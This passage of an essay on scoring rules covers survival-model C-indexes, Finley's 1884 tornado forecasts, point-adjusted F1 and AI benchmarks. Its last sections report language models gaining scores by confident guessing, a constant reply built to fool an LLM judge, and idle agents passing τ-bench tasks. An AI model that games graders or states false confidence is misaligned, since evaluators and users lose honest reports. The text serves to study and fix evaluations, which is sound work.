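| Antolini's index: survival chances at the time of the earlier event | 0.852 | 0.757 |
| Harrell's index: expected mortality, a total of predicted risk over time | 0.859 | 0.878 |
| Harrell's index: survival chances at a randomly chosen time | 0.859 | 0.851 |
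| Harrell's index: survival chances at the forest's best time | 0.859 | 0.897 |
| Harrell's index: average survival time from incomplete curves | 0.141 | 0.104 |

The Cox model clearly beats the forest when both are scored with Antolini's index. A careless comparison could reverse that ranking by setting the forest's C-index of 0.897 against the Cox model's 0.852, but those numbers come from different indices, and the 0.897 also comes from choosing the best time after seeing the results. With only about 100 rats in the test set, some of the smaller gaps may be chance.

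The last row shows how much an unstated processing step can change the result. The Cox model's 0.141 is exactly 1 minus 0.859, the value that completely reversing the ranking would give. Most rats had not had the event when the study ended, so their predicted curves never reach zero. A likely explanation is that the software calculated each average using only events within the study and left out the chance of surviving past its end. A low-risk rat with a 5% chance of an event at around week 80 then gets an "average survival time" of 4 weeks, while a high-risk rat with a 40% chance gets 32.

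C-hacking is a different problem from impropriety because it doesn't require any forecaster to misreport. Even with a proper index, researchers could pick the most flattering result. Sonabend and colleagues recommend choosing the index and the processing steps before running the experiment, and stating both.

### Ranking patients by treatment benefit

Ranking scores also have problems when the outcome has more than two levels. The concordance statistic for benefit extends the C-index to measure how well a model ranks patients by how much a treatment will help them. It takes pairs of patients who benefited by different amounts and calculates how often the model predicted more benefit for the one who benefited more.

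Xia and colleagues show that the best possible predictor can score below random guessing. In their example, surgery can harm a patient (−1), make no difference (0) or help (+1), and the patients are split evenly between two grades of tumour.

| Tumour grade | Harmed | No difference | Helped | Average benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 25% | 1% | 74% | 0.49 |
| High | 14% | 18% | 68% | 0.54 |

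The best predictor assigns each group its true average gain, 0.49 for low-grade patients and 0.54 for high-grade patients. High-grade patients gain more on average because surgery harms fewer of them. But low-grade patients are more likely to be in the top category, and the index counts only which patient gained more, not by how much. In a pair with one patient of each grade, the low-grade patient gains more 23.8% of the time and the high-grade patient 22.2%. The best predictor therefore scores 0.491, below the 0.5 that a coin flip scores.

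A gap of 0.009 hardly matters in practice, but Xia and colleagues searched many other combinations and found scores as low as 0.419. The probabilities they give for that lowest case make the two average benefits equal, at 0.94, which would leave nothing to rank. A tiny change to the probabilities separates the averages and still gives a score of about 0.42, so the conclusion holds.

Another weakness of the index is that its score can depend on how researchers pair patients. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment, so researchers have to pair each treated patient with a similar untreated one. Xia and colleagues found that two accepted ways of choosing the pairs usually gave scores within 0.05 of each other, but could differ by as much as 0.25.

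As an alternative, they suggest measuring how widely the predicted benefits vary. This avoids the problems above, but a measure computed from the predictions alone would be easy to game. A program could output large random numbers and appear to discriminate very well. Such a measure makes sense only after a check that the predictions are calibrated.

### Brier scores for censored data

The Brier score is the obvious alternative for survival data because it reflects both calibration and ranking, while calibration errors and ranking scores each capture only one. Censoring makes the Brier score hard to compute too. If a patient leaves the study after six months, nobody knows whether they died within the year the forecast covered.

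The usual solution gives extra weight to the patients whose outcomes are known. Let p be the predicted risk of the event by time t, and let G(u) be the chance that a patient who has not had the event is still under observation at time u. The adjusted score is

- (1 − p)²/G(u), if the event happened at time u, no later than t
- p²/G(t), if the patient was still under observation at t without the event
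- 0, if the patient left before t without the event.

David Rindt and co-authors disputed in 2022 that scores of this kind are proper. Whether they are depends on G. If leaving the study is unrelated to a patient's health, researchers see an event at time u with probability G(u), and the weight 1/G(u) exactly makes up for the events they miss. The same goes for patients without the event. The expected score is then q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², where q is the true risk, the same as for the ordinary Brier score. So with the right G, the adjusted score is strictly proper.

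Researchers have to estimate G, and they often use one estimate for everybody. Suppose two clinics treat equal numbers of patients, all with a true risk of 30%. Any events happen early, before anyone drops out. Half of the remaining patients at clinic A then drop out before time t, and nobody drops out at clinic B. The pooled estimate of G(t) is 0.75, which is too high for clinic A and too low for clinic B.

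With those weights, the best report is 39% for patients at clinic A and 24% for patients at clinic B, although their risks are identical. These false reports lower the expected score from 0.210 to 0.205. A machine-learning model that takes the clinic's name as an input could learn this distortion from the data without anyone intending to cheat. Estimating G separately for each clinic removes the distortion, but a real study may have many such differences, and researchers may not know about all of them.

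Sonabend and colleagues recommend adding a proper score such as the right-censored log loss to any analysis of discrimination. For a patient who had the event, the loss is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability density at the time of the event. For a patient who left, it is minus the logarithm of the predicted chance of surviving past the time they left. The loss doesn't use G, so errors in estimating G can't affect it. In the two-clinic example, the best report under this loss is 30% for everyone. However, the loss requires a full survival distribution, and many models give only a relative risk.

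### When only the order matters

That limitation is also the simplest argument for ranking scores. *Explainable machine learning can outperform Cox regression predictions and provide insights in breast cancer survival*, for example, compared models whose risk scores have an arbitrary scale. It makes no sense to ask whether a risk score of 2.3 is calibrated, so the paper used Harrell's C-index.

Some decisions also depend only on how cases are ranked. Suppose a hospital wants to fill 100 places in a screening programme with the patients at highest risk. If a model reports every risk as a hundredth of its true value, the ranking is still correct, and the hospital will select the same 100 people as it would using the true risks. The model would have a worse calibration error and Brier score because of a fault that doesn't affect the decision.

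The defence holds only if the score rewards the order that the decision needs. In the example of the operation and the drug, a hospital that wants to prevent deaths in the coming year should put the operation patients first, but the lifetime C-index gives the opposite order a higher score. In the surgery example, a hospital with too few surgeons gains most by treating high-grade patients first, but the index for benefit is slightly higher when low-grade patients come first. The C-index also weights every usable pair equally, although only the patients near the hundredth place affect who gets in.

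A ranking score is not enough when a decision depends on the size of the risk. *Comparison of the Cox Proportional Hazards Model and Random Survival Forest Algorithm* cites an earlier warning that comparing ranks may favour the model with less accurate predictions. The forecasts of 0.001 and 0.002 have the same AUC as the true risks, but if doctors use them to treat everyone whose risk is above 20%, they will treat nobody, not even the third of patients whose illness has a 70% chance of returning.

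## Yes/no forecasts of rare events

Sometimes a forecaster has to say yes or no, for instance when deciding whether to issue a storm warning. The obvious score for such forecasts is accuracy, the share that turn out to be right. But if the event is rare, a program that always predicts "no" will be right almost every time.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

In the best-known case, J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast twice a day from March to May 1884 whether conditions in each of 18 districts were favourable for tornadoes. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the results into one table, counting "favourable" as a forecast of a tornado.

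| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. Two months after he published his results, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that anyone could have forecast "no tornado" every time, without studying the weather, and been right 2,752 times, or 98.2% of the time.

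The whole difference comes from Finley's 100 tornado forecasts. If he had changed them all to "no tornado", he would have lost 28 correct answers and gained 72. Jolliffe's *Playing the score* states that, in general, switching some forecasts in either direction can't improve accuracy if most of the "yes" forecasts and most of the "no" forecasts are right.

Finley's eight-hour forecasts for May meet that condition, since 8 of the 10 tornado forecasts came true. Their accuracy was 98.6%, compared with 97.5% for always saying "no tornado". So the constant answer wins when most of the forecaster's warnings are false alarms, not simply because the event is rare.

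### Why "no tornado" wins

Accuracy is a proper score. It equals 1 minus the misclassification error, which, as Brehmer and Gneiting stress, is proper though not strictly proper. For a single forecast, this error is 0 if the answer is right and 1 if it is wrong. They call it the zero-one score and show that absolute error turns into it when modified so that no forecast has a better expected score than the honest one.

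Accuracy counts every probability below one half as "no". A forecaster who believes there is a 28% chance of a tornado gains nothing by misreporting, because 0.28 already counts as "no", the answer more likely to be right. Forecasts of 0, 0.1 and 0.49 would get the same score. Always answering "no" does so well because accuracy ignores these differences.

Finley's forecasts contained a lot of information of that kind. A tornado followed 28% of his "tornado" forecasts and 0.9% of his "no tornado" forecasts. The table shows how he would have scored if he had stated those two percentages as probabilities. Because they are known only in hindsight, the table slightly overstates how well he would have done.

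| Forecast | Accuracy | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28% for his "tornado" cases, 0.9% for the rest | 98.2% | 0.0153 |
| The base rate, 1.8%, every time | 98.2% | 0.0179 |
| 0 every time | 98.2% | 0.0182 |
| Finley's actual answers, as 1 or 0 | 96.6% | 0.0339 |

The first three rows tie on accuracy. The Brier score, which is strictly proper, ranks the informed probabilities first. It ranks Finley's actual answers last because a flat "tornado" expresses far more certainty than a 28% chance justifies.

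Accuracy treats a missed tornado and a false alarm as equally bad, but few people living in a tornado district would agree. Murphy's history quotes Nichols, who argued in 1890 that a lower probability is enough to justify a warning when a correct warning is more valuable relative to the harm of a false one. On Finley's figures, his forecasts were better than never issuing a warning if a missed tornado is more than about 2.6 times (72/28) as bad as a false alarm.

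### The skill scores of the 1880s

Gilbert thought Finley's "serious fallacy" was to treat forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado" as equally difficult. He and others soon proposed scores that gave no credit for easy successes. Finley's forecasts produced a = 28 hits, b = 72 false alarms, c = 23 misses and d = 2,680 correct "no" forecasts, for a total of n = 2,803. Forecasting "tornado" 100 times at random would produce an average of r = (a + b)(a + c)/n hits, or about 1.8.

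| Proposed by | Formula | Finley's score | Later name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gilbert, 1884 | a/(a + b + c) | 0.228 | Threat score, critical success index |
| Gilbert, 1884 | (a − r)/(a + b + c − r) | 0.216 | Equitable threat score |
| Peirce, 1884 | a/(a + c) − b/(b + d) | 0.523 | Peirce skill score, true skill statistic |
| Doolittle, 1888 | 2(ad − bc)/[(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)] | 0.355 | Heidke skill score |

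Higher scores are better on all four measures, and always saying "no tornado" scores 0 on each. Forecasters still use them, mostly under names that later authors gave them.

The philosopher C. S. Peirce derived his score by imagining that an infallible forecaster makes some of the forecasts and a random guesser makes the rest, then asking what mixture would produce the observed table. For Finley's tornado forecasts, the infallible forecaster would make 52% of the forecasts, and the guesser would say "tornado" in about 5.5% of the rest.

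The mathematician M. H. Doolittle derived the last score in the table by correcting Finley's accuracy for chance, but he didn't recommend it. He thought averaging the success rates of two such different kinds of forecast was worthless, and that removing chance from such percentages "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". Heidke proposed the same score again in 1926.

The odds ratio, ad/(bc), is about 45 for Finley, which means the odds of a tornado were about 45 times as high after a forecast of "tornado" as after "no tornado". CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page on an Australian government website, wrongly explains this as odds of roughly 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit and not a false alarm. In fact, 72 of the 100 tornado forecasts were false alarms.

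### Equitability

In 1992, Gandin and Murphy called a score equitable if all random and constant forecasts have the same expected score, usually zero. Accuracy is not equitable, because always saying "no tornado" scores 98.2% on Finley's data and always saying "tornado" scores 1.8%. The Peirce score is equitable because it subtracts the fraction of non-events that were forecast "yes" from the fraction of events that were. If someone says "yes" at random a tenth of the time, both fractions average a tenth, so the expected score is zero.

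Hogan, Ferro and colleagues (2010) explain in *Equitability Revisited* that if two kinds of random forecast have different expected scores, a forecaster with some skill can rank below the better-scoring kind. That forecaster would then score better by guessing.

They also show that the "equitable threat score" isn't equitable, because its expected value for random forecasts is always above zero. That value drops below 0.01 once there are more than about 30 forecasts, so the flaw hardly matters for a record as long as Finley's. It matters much more for some other scores. With 1,000 forecasts of an event that happens 2% of the time, random forecasts with the right proportion of "yes" forecasts have an expected odds ratio skill score of around −0.5, and it takes more than 25,000 forecasts to bring that within 0.01 of zero.

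An equitable score can still give forecasters a reason to change their forecasts. Under the Peirce score, one more "yes" raises the hit rate by 1/51 if a tornado comes and the false-alarm rate by 1/2,752 if it doesn't. Forecasters therefore raise their expected score by saying "yes" whenever the chance of a tornado is above the base rate, which was 1.8%. Suppose Finley could have picked out 300 of his "no tornado" cases in which 10 of the 23 missed tornadoes occurred. Changing those to "tornado" would have raised his Peirce score from 0.52 to 0.61, but also his false alarms from 72 to 362.

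Whether that counts as hedging depends on the instructions given to the forecaster. Jolliffe points out that a forecaster who must answer yes or no can rarely report a true belief, because the belief is a probability. Meteorologists therefore ask whether a score is consistent with the rule forecasters were told to follow. The Peirce score is consistent with saying yes when the probability of the event is above the base rate, and accuracy is consistent with saying yes when it is above one half.

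An evaluation can be improper in the strict sense when the cut-off used to turn probabilities into yes/no forecasts does not match the score. Suppose evaluators count probabilities of at least one half as "yes" and then compute the Peirce score with a known base rate of 1.8%. A forecaster who believes the chance is 28% gains by reporting 60%, because the honest report would count as "no". The zero-one score does not create this incentive with the same cut-off, because it gives misses and false alarms equal weight.

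### A rare-event score that rewards constant alarms

Many scores settle at an uninformative value such as 0 as events become rarer, which makes it hard to compare forecasts of extreme weather. In 2008 Stephenson and co-authors proposed the extreme dependency score to avoid this. If p is the base rate and H is the hit rate, the share of events that the forecaster predicted, the score is

(log p − log H)/(log p + log H).

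A perfect score is 1. The formula doesn't include false alarms, so a program that always predicts "yes" has a hit rate of 1 and gets a perfect score. Finley's hit rate was 28/51, or 55%, for a score of 0.74. Someone who predicted a tornado at random 60% of the time would expect a hit rate of 60% and a score of 0.77.

Ferro and Stephenson show in *Extremal Dependence Indices* that a forecaster gains under this score by saying "yes" whenever the event has any chance at all. The definition of a proper scoring rule doesn't strictly apply to the score, because it is calculated from a whole set of forecasts, like the criterion for prediction intervals that Khosravi and co-authors used. But the score still rewards forecasters for saying things they don't believe.

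Defenders of the score say evaluators should first adjust the forecasts so that the number of "yes" forecasts equals the number of events. Evaluators can do this by moving the threshold for a "yes" if the forecasts come from an underlying number, such as a forecast amount of rain. They can't do it with a bare list of answers like Finley's, and Ferro and Stephenson advise against using the score in such cases.

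Ferro and Stephenson also propose a replacement, the extremal dependence index, which puts the false-alarm rate F in place of p in the formula. With enough data, random forecasts have equal hit and false-alarm rates and score 0, however often the forecast is "yes". Finley's forecasts score 0.72. Ferro and Stephenson describe the index as harder, but not impossible, to hedge.

### F1 and point adjustment

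Machine-learning researchers face the same problem when they look for anomalies in time series, such as faults in a spacecraft or attacks on a server. A detector raises an alarm at some points in the series, and the evaluator compares those points with the ones people have labelled anomalous. Most points are normal, so accuracy would again favour a detector that never raises an alarm.

Researchers usually report the F1 score instead. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, a/(a + b), and recall is the share of anomalous points that the detector flags, a/(a + c). Then

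F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall) = 2a/(2a + b + c).

A higher F1 is better, and 1 is perfect. F1 always ranks detectors in the same order as Gilbert's first score from 1884, because F1 equals 2v/(1 + v), where v is Gilbert's score. Finley's F1 is 0.37.

Real anomalies often last a while, and one alarm may be enough to get an engineer's attention. Point adjustment, a protocol that Xu and co-authors introduced in 2018, reflects this. If the detector flags at least one point in a labelled stretch, the evaluator treats every point in that stretch as flagged, then computes F1.

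For example, a series of 10,000 points might have five anomalous stretches of 100 points each, so that 5% of its points are anomalous. A program that raises alarms at random at 2% of points will raise 200 alarms on average, 10 on anomalous points and 190 on normal ones. Its precision is 5%, its recall is 2%, and its F1 is about 0.03.

With point adjustment, the program gets full credit for any 100-point stretch that contains at least one alarm. The chance of that is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%, so the program gets credit for about 434 of the 500 anomalous points. It still has 190 false alarms, so its precision becomes 434/624, or 70%, and its F1 rises to 0.77.

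An engineer who investigated these alarms would find that 19 out of 20 were false, although the adjusted precision is 70%. One lucky alarm counts as 100 correctly flagged points, while a false alarm counts as only one error. Longer anomalies make this worse. If the stretches were 1,000 points long, random alarms at 0.4% of points would get an adjusted F1 of about 0.95.

A detector that flags every point in three of the five stretches and raises no false alarms has an F1 of 0.75 with or without point adjustment. With adjustment, it scores lower than the random program. Adding random alarms at 1% of points would raise its adjusted F1 to about 0.84 but lower its plain F1 to 0.67. Point-adjusted F1 isn't a scoring rule in the narrow sense either, but it has the defect of an improper one, because a detector can score higher by raising alarms where it has no reason to expect an anomaly.

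### Random scores against published detectors

In a 2022 AAAI paper, Kim and co-authors tested randomly drawn anomaly scores on real benchmarks. *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) reports that the random scores had the highest adjusted F1 on most of the data sets, ahead of state-of-the-art methods, but the worst plain F1. Comparisons based on adjusted F1 therefore couldn't show that a published detector was better than chance.

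The point-adjustment code does what its designers intended, but it uses the true labels to edit a detector's output before scoring it. *Position* (2024) singles out this feature and calls the adjusted score flawed, but reports it for completeness because so many others use it.

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep the idea of one alarm per anomaly without rewarding chance. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes a version that gives credit only if an alarm comes soon after the anomaly starts. It also notes that computing precision before the adjustment would avoid the problem. Kim and co-authors proposed PA%K, which adjusts a stretch only if the detector flags at least K% of it.

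*Time Series Anomaly Detection using Diffusion-based Models* (2023) points out that K = 0 is ordinary point adjustment, while K = 100 penalises a detector for missing a single point. It therefore computes F1 at many values of K and uses the area under the resulting curve. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) proves that, all else equal, PA%K always rises when a detector flags part of a stretch it had missed completely.

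The next table applies these versions to the series of 10,000 points. In the last column, the random program uses the alarm rate that gives it the best score.

| Version of F1 | Random alarms at 2% of points | Random alarms at the best rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Point-adjusted | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Adjusted only after an alarm in the first 10 points | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Adjusted only if at least 20% of the stretch is flagged | 0.03 | 0.27 |
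| Adjusted recall, unadjusted precision | 0.09 | 0.10 |

PA%K looks as strict as plain F1 when tested only with sparse random alarms. But random alarms at a quarter of all points usually flag at least 20% of each anomalous stretch, and score 0.27. Leaving precision unadjusted works best here, because random alarms are then right only 5% of the time and F1 can't exceed about 0.10 at any alarm rate.

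### What newer benchmarks use

Some recent work has dropped point adjustment. *RATFM* (2025), a paper on a new detector, omits adjusted F1 because the adjustment often makes recall unrealistically high. It reports plain F1 and two newer measures, VUS-ROC and VUS-PR. Both use the detector's raw anomaly scores instead of yes/no alarms, and give partial credit for high scores close to a labelled anomaly. VUS-ROC extends the area under the ROC curve, and VUS-PR extends the area under the precision-recall curve. The TSB-AD benchmark recommends VUS-PR as its main measure.

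*A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) treats resistance to random or sparse alarms as a separate property that a metric should have. It notes that some metrics have this property because they score each point individually. But it assigns the property mainly based on a metric's design, so the metrics it classes as resistant still need to be tested.

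Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested eleven replacement metrics by feeding them scores from programs with no skill. These programs produced independent random numbers, a slowly drifting random walk, or isolated spikes. The main data set was the UCR Anomaly Archive, which has 250 series with one anomaly each, and where typically only 0.34% of points are anomalous. Lyu measured how often a program with no skill reached 90% of the score of the best of six real detectors, first with one attempt per series and then with the best of several.

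| Metric | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Affiliation F1 | 11% of series | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| PA%K, with K = 20 | 1% | 4% | 7% |

With a single random attempt, none of the replacements was nearly as vulnerable as point adjustment. The most lenient was Affiliation F1, which credits alarms close in time to an anomaly, and a typical random attempt scored 0.68. Results were similar on five other benchmarks, except that on one of them, NAB, a precision-recall measure also became vulnerable with many attempts.

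VUS-ROC and VUS-PR differ so much because the anomalies are rare. If a score drifts slowly, all the points in a short anomaly get nearly the same score, so the whole anomaly can land almost anywhere in the ranking. Landing in the top tenth is enough for an area under the ROC curve of about 0.9, and that will happen by luck in a few tries. But if 0.34% of points are anomalous, an anomaly just inside the top tenth has about 30 normal points ranked above it for each anomalous point, so precision is very low.

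Picking the best of many attempts exploits luck, so it doesn't show that any of these metrics is improper. It also overstates the usual danger. Lyu picks the best attempt separately for each series, but a researcher who tries several random seeds would normally report one seed for the whole benchmark, and good and bad luck would largely cancel over 250 series. The six real detectors are also fairly simple, and stronger ones would be harder to match. Lyu's advice to report single runs, or to report the number of runs, still seems sensible, especially for benchmarks with only a few series.

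## Constant answers and idle agents on AI benchmarks

Always forecasting "no tornado" beat Finley on accuracy. Trivial strategies can do well on AI benchmarks too. A language model can gain points by guessing when it doesn't know the answer, an agent can pass tasks by doing nothing, and a program that predicts the same average every time can beat a deep neural network. Only some of these results come from the scoring formula.

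### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Most language-model benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring is one reason models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. They asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave three wrong dates in three attempts.

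A model whose best guess has probability p of being right earns p points on average by guessing and 0 by answering "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever p is above zero, even if the guess is a random birthday with about a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

On multiple-choice tests, guessing can raise a score enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose one model answers 60% of the questions correctly and says "I don't know" to the rest, so it scores 60%. Another can answer only 55% and picks at random among four options for the rest. It scores about 66%, although about a third of its answers are wrong and the first model made no errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini,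 although o4-mini got more than three quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini, which often abstained, made far fewer errors.

Whether this marking is improper depends on the instructions, as it did for yes/no storm warnings. If the instructions ask for a best guess, naming the most likely answer is honest and nothing else scores better, so the marking is proper. It is still uninformative, because a lucky guess scores the same as a known fact. If the instructions say to answer only when confident, the marking is improper, because a model scores better by ignoring them.

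Kalai and co-authors checked ten popular benchmarks in 2025, and nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades replies from 1 to 10. Even there, the grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score below a fair reply that contains false statements. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) looked at four benchmarks and found that none rewarded abstaining.

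### Charging for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to take points away for errors. The evaluator picks a threshold t, gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and charges t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is above t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3. A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from answering, so it should abstain.

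| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score from answering at 60% confidence | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, which would put the break-even point at two thirds. The 2026 article gives the correct penalty, 3.

The American SAT used to penalise wrong answers, and some Indian entrance exams have done so too. Kalai and co-authors add that each question should state the confidence threshold, and that established benchmarks should adopt the penalties instead of leaving them to specialised tests of hallucination. A stated threshold lets one model be bold or cautious as each question requires. Otherwise, a bold model wins under small penalties and a cautious one under large penalties, and developers can keep arguing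 about which penalty is right.

Some papers use the same rule on a different scale. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so answering has an expected score of p − t.

At any single threshold the rule is proper but not strictly proper, because 76% and 99% confidence both lead to the same answer at t = 0.75. Moon (2026) notes in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that proper scoring rules are mixtures of threshold scores like this one. If a model answers whenever its confidence p is above t, its rescaled score averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is p − p²/2 for a right answer and −p²/2 for a wrong one. This equals half a point for being right, minus half the Brier score of the stated confidence.

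The half point is essential. If evaluators applied the Brier score only to the stated confidence, a program could get a perfect score by answering "banana" to every question with 0% confidence.

### Saying "I don't know" every time

To test their proposal, Kalai and colleagues gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models of late 2025. They then added a simple safeguard against false answers, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table shows the results when the questions didn't mention the scoring.

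| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with safeguard | Right minus wrong, alone | Right minus wrong, with safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Scoring by accuracy favors leaving the safeguard out of all four models, while a penalty of 1 per error favors including it, even when the models aren't told about the penalty. Stating the rule also helped, raising GPT-5's score without the safeguard from 0.05 to 0.18. Kalai and co-authors also report that the safeguard helps when errors carry no penalty and the models are told this in the question. But in that condition they had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so this isn't quite the same safeguard.

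At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard. A program that prints "I don't know" every time would have beaten them. The score is working as intended here, even though the result resembles the failure that the penalty was meant to fix. Any model can get zero by declining every question, so a negative score means that the model answered too many questions it should have declined. Scoring below zero is like losing to climatology under the Brier score.

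Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models and found that they largely ignored a stated threshold. All 12 scored below zero at t = 0.75. Adding a line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. Moon then told each model the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so the model only had to compare that number with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models scored 0.04 on average.

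These models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The four larger models in the SimpleQA test abstained more as t rose, though not enough. Still, Moon's result shows that wording alone can produce a high abstention rate, so a high rate isn't necessarily a sign of good judgement. Moon also describes an earlier test, RiskEval, in which models barely changed how often they abstained as the stated penalty rose. Their scores improved when the evaluators applied the threshold to the models' stated confidence afterwards, so the stated confidence held some useful information about the models' limits that their decisions didn't reflect.

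### Who has adopted penalties

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which cites the argument about guessing, scores factual answers on a scale from −100 to 100. A wrong answer cancels a right one and declining scores 0, so the confidence threshold for answering is 0.5. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that four of 40 models scored above 0, with Gemini 3 Pro first at 13 points. A program that declined every question would have scored 0, matching or beating the other 36.

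Artificial Analysis now calls this measure the Net Score. It also publishes a hallucination rate, which is lowest for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at 4%. Like coverage for prediction intervals, the rate is uninformative by itself, because a program that never answers has a rate of zero.

Anthropic has used a similar net score, with one point off per error, in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.6. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests systems that answer questions from a set of documents, deducts 4 points per error, so a system should answer only if it is more than 80% confident. The evaluators didn't tell the systems about the penalty because they wanted to measure how the products behave as sold. Kalai and co-authors see some merit in this, since real users rarely state a confidence threshold. But most of these measures were added alongside the older benchmarks, while the original proposal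 was to change the older benchmarks.

A badly chosen reward for abstaining can leave the incentive to guess in place. *VB* (2026) tests whether models can judge if something is visible in a photograph. An abstention scores 0.25, a wrong answer scores 0, and a right answer scores the confidence the model stated. The designers gave wrong answers zero so that low-confidence errors would earn no points. But if a model's answer has probability q of being right by its own estimate, and it states confidence c, its expected score is q · c, which is highest at c = 1 whatever q is. When q is 0.6, stating 0.6 honestly gives an expected score of 0.36, while claiming certainty gives 0.60.

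This score is improper, and it also rewards guessing over abstaining. If every question has one correct answer, either "visible" or "not visible", a program that flips a coin and claims certainty scores 0.5 on average, twice what it would get for abstaining.

### One reply that wins most comparisons

Tasks such as "write a cover letter" have no answer key, so evaluators often use a second language model as a judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the judge compares a model's replies to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. The model's score is the share of comparisons it wins, adjusted for the length of its replies.

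*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant reply to every instruction. It won 86.5% of its comparisons on one benchmark, and scored 83.0 on a similar one, Arena-Hard-Auto, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The researchers wrote the reply to mislead the judge and did not use the benchmark instructions to write it, so keeping the instructions secret would not have prevented this.

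The grader is at fault here, because the share of comparisons won is a reasonable score and a competent judge would have rejected the constant reply nearly every time.

WebArena tests agents that use websites, and the right answer to some of its tasks is "N/A" because nobody can complete them. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that the benchmark's model judge accepted an empty reply as correct on these tasks, so an agent could pass them without the carefully crafted answer that the null model needed. This flaw and loose text matching, which ignored irrelevant material in an answer, together inflated scores by 1.4 to 5.2%.

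A simple text-matching script isn't always safer than a language model judge. When Moon compared graders with hand-checked labels on 240 replies, a language model agreed with the labels on 97.1% and a script on 83.8%.

Judges' errors also weaken penalties for guessing. Suppose a judge marks one wrong answer in ten as correct. An answer that is right with probability p then gets credit with probability p + 0.1(1 − p), which reaches 0.75 when p is about 0.72. A model could therefore gain by answering at 73% confidence, even though the stated threshold is 75%.

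### Agents that pass by doing nothing

An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to search a database or change a booking. The benchmark τ-bench puts an agent in the role of a customer-service worker, with a simulated customer, a database and a written policy. Its airline tasks include changing a flight. A script marks most of these tasks by comparing the final database with the one that correct work would have produced.

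Zhu and co-authors found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. The idle agent did so well because 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, for instance because the customer wants to change a ticket that can't be changed under the rules. The correct final database for such a task is the original one, which an idle agent leaves unchanged. Only 6% of the retail tasks are impossible, so an idle agent passes far fewer of them.

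An agent could also pass 2% of the airline tasks by copying out the whole database, because the script searches the agent's reply for certain text from it. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this kind of answer overstates performance by 40%.

The idle agent would have done well against much stronger models too. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 evaluations with different models on 50 of the airline tasks, all with the same agent software. Here are some of its results, with the idle agent's figure from the audit added:

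| Agent | Airline tasks passed |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44% |
| Idle agent | 38% |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 30% |
| o3, medium effort | 20% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10% |

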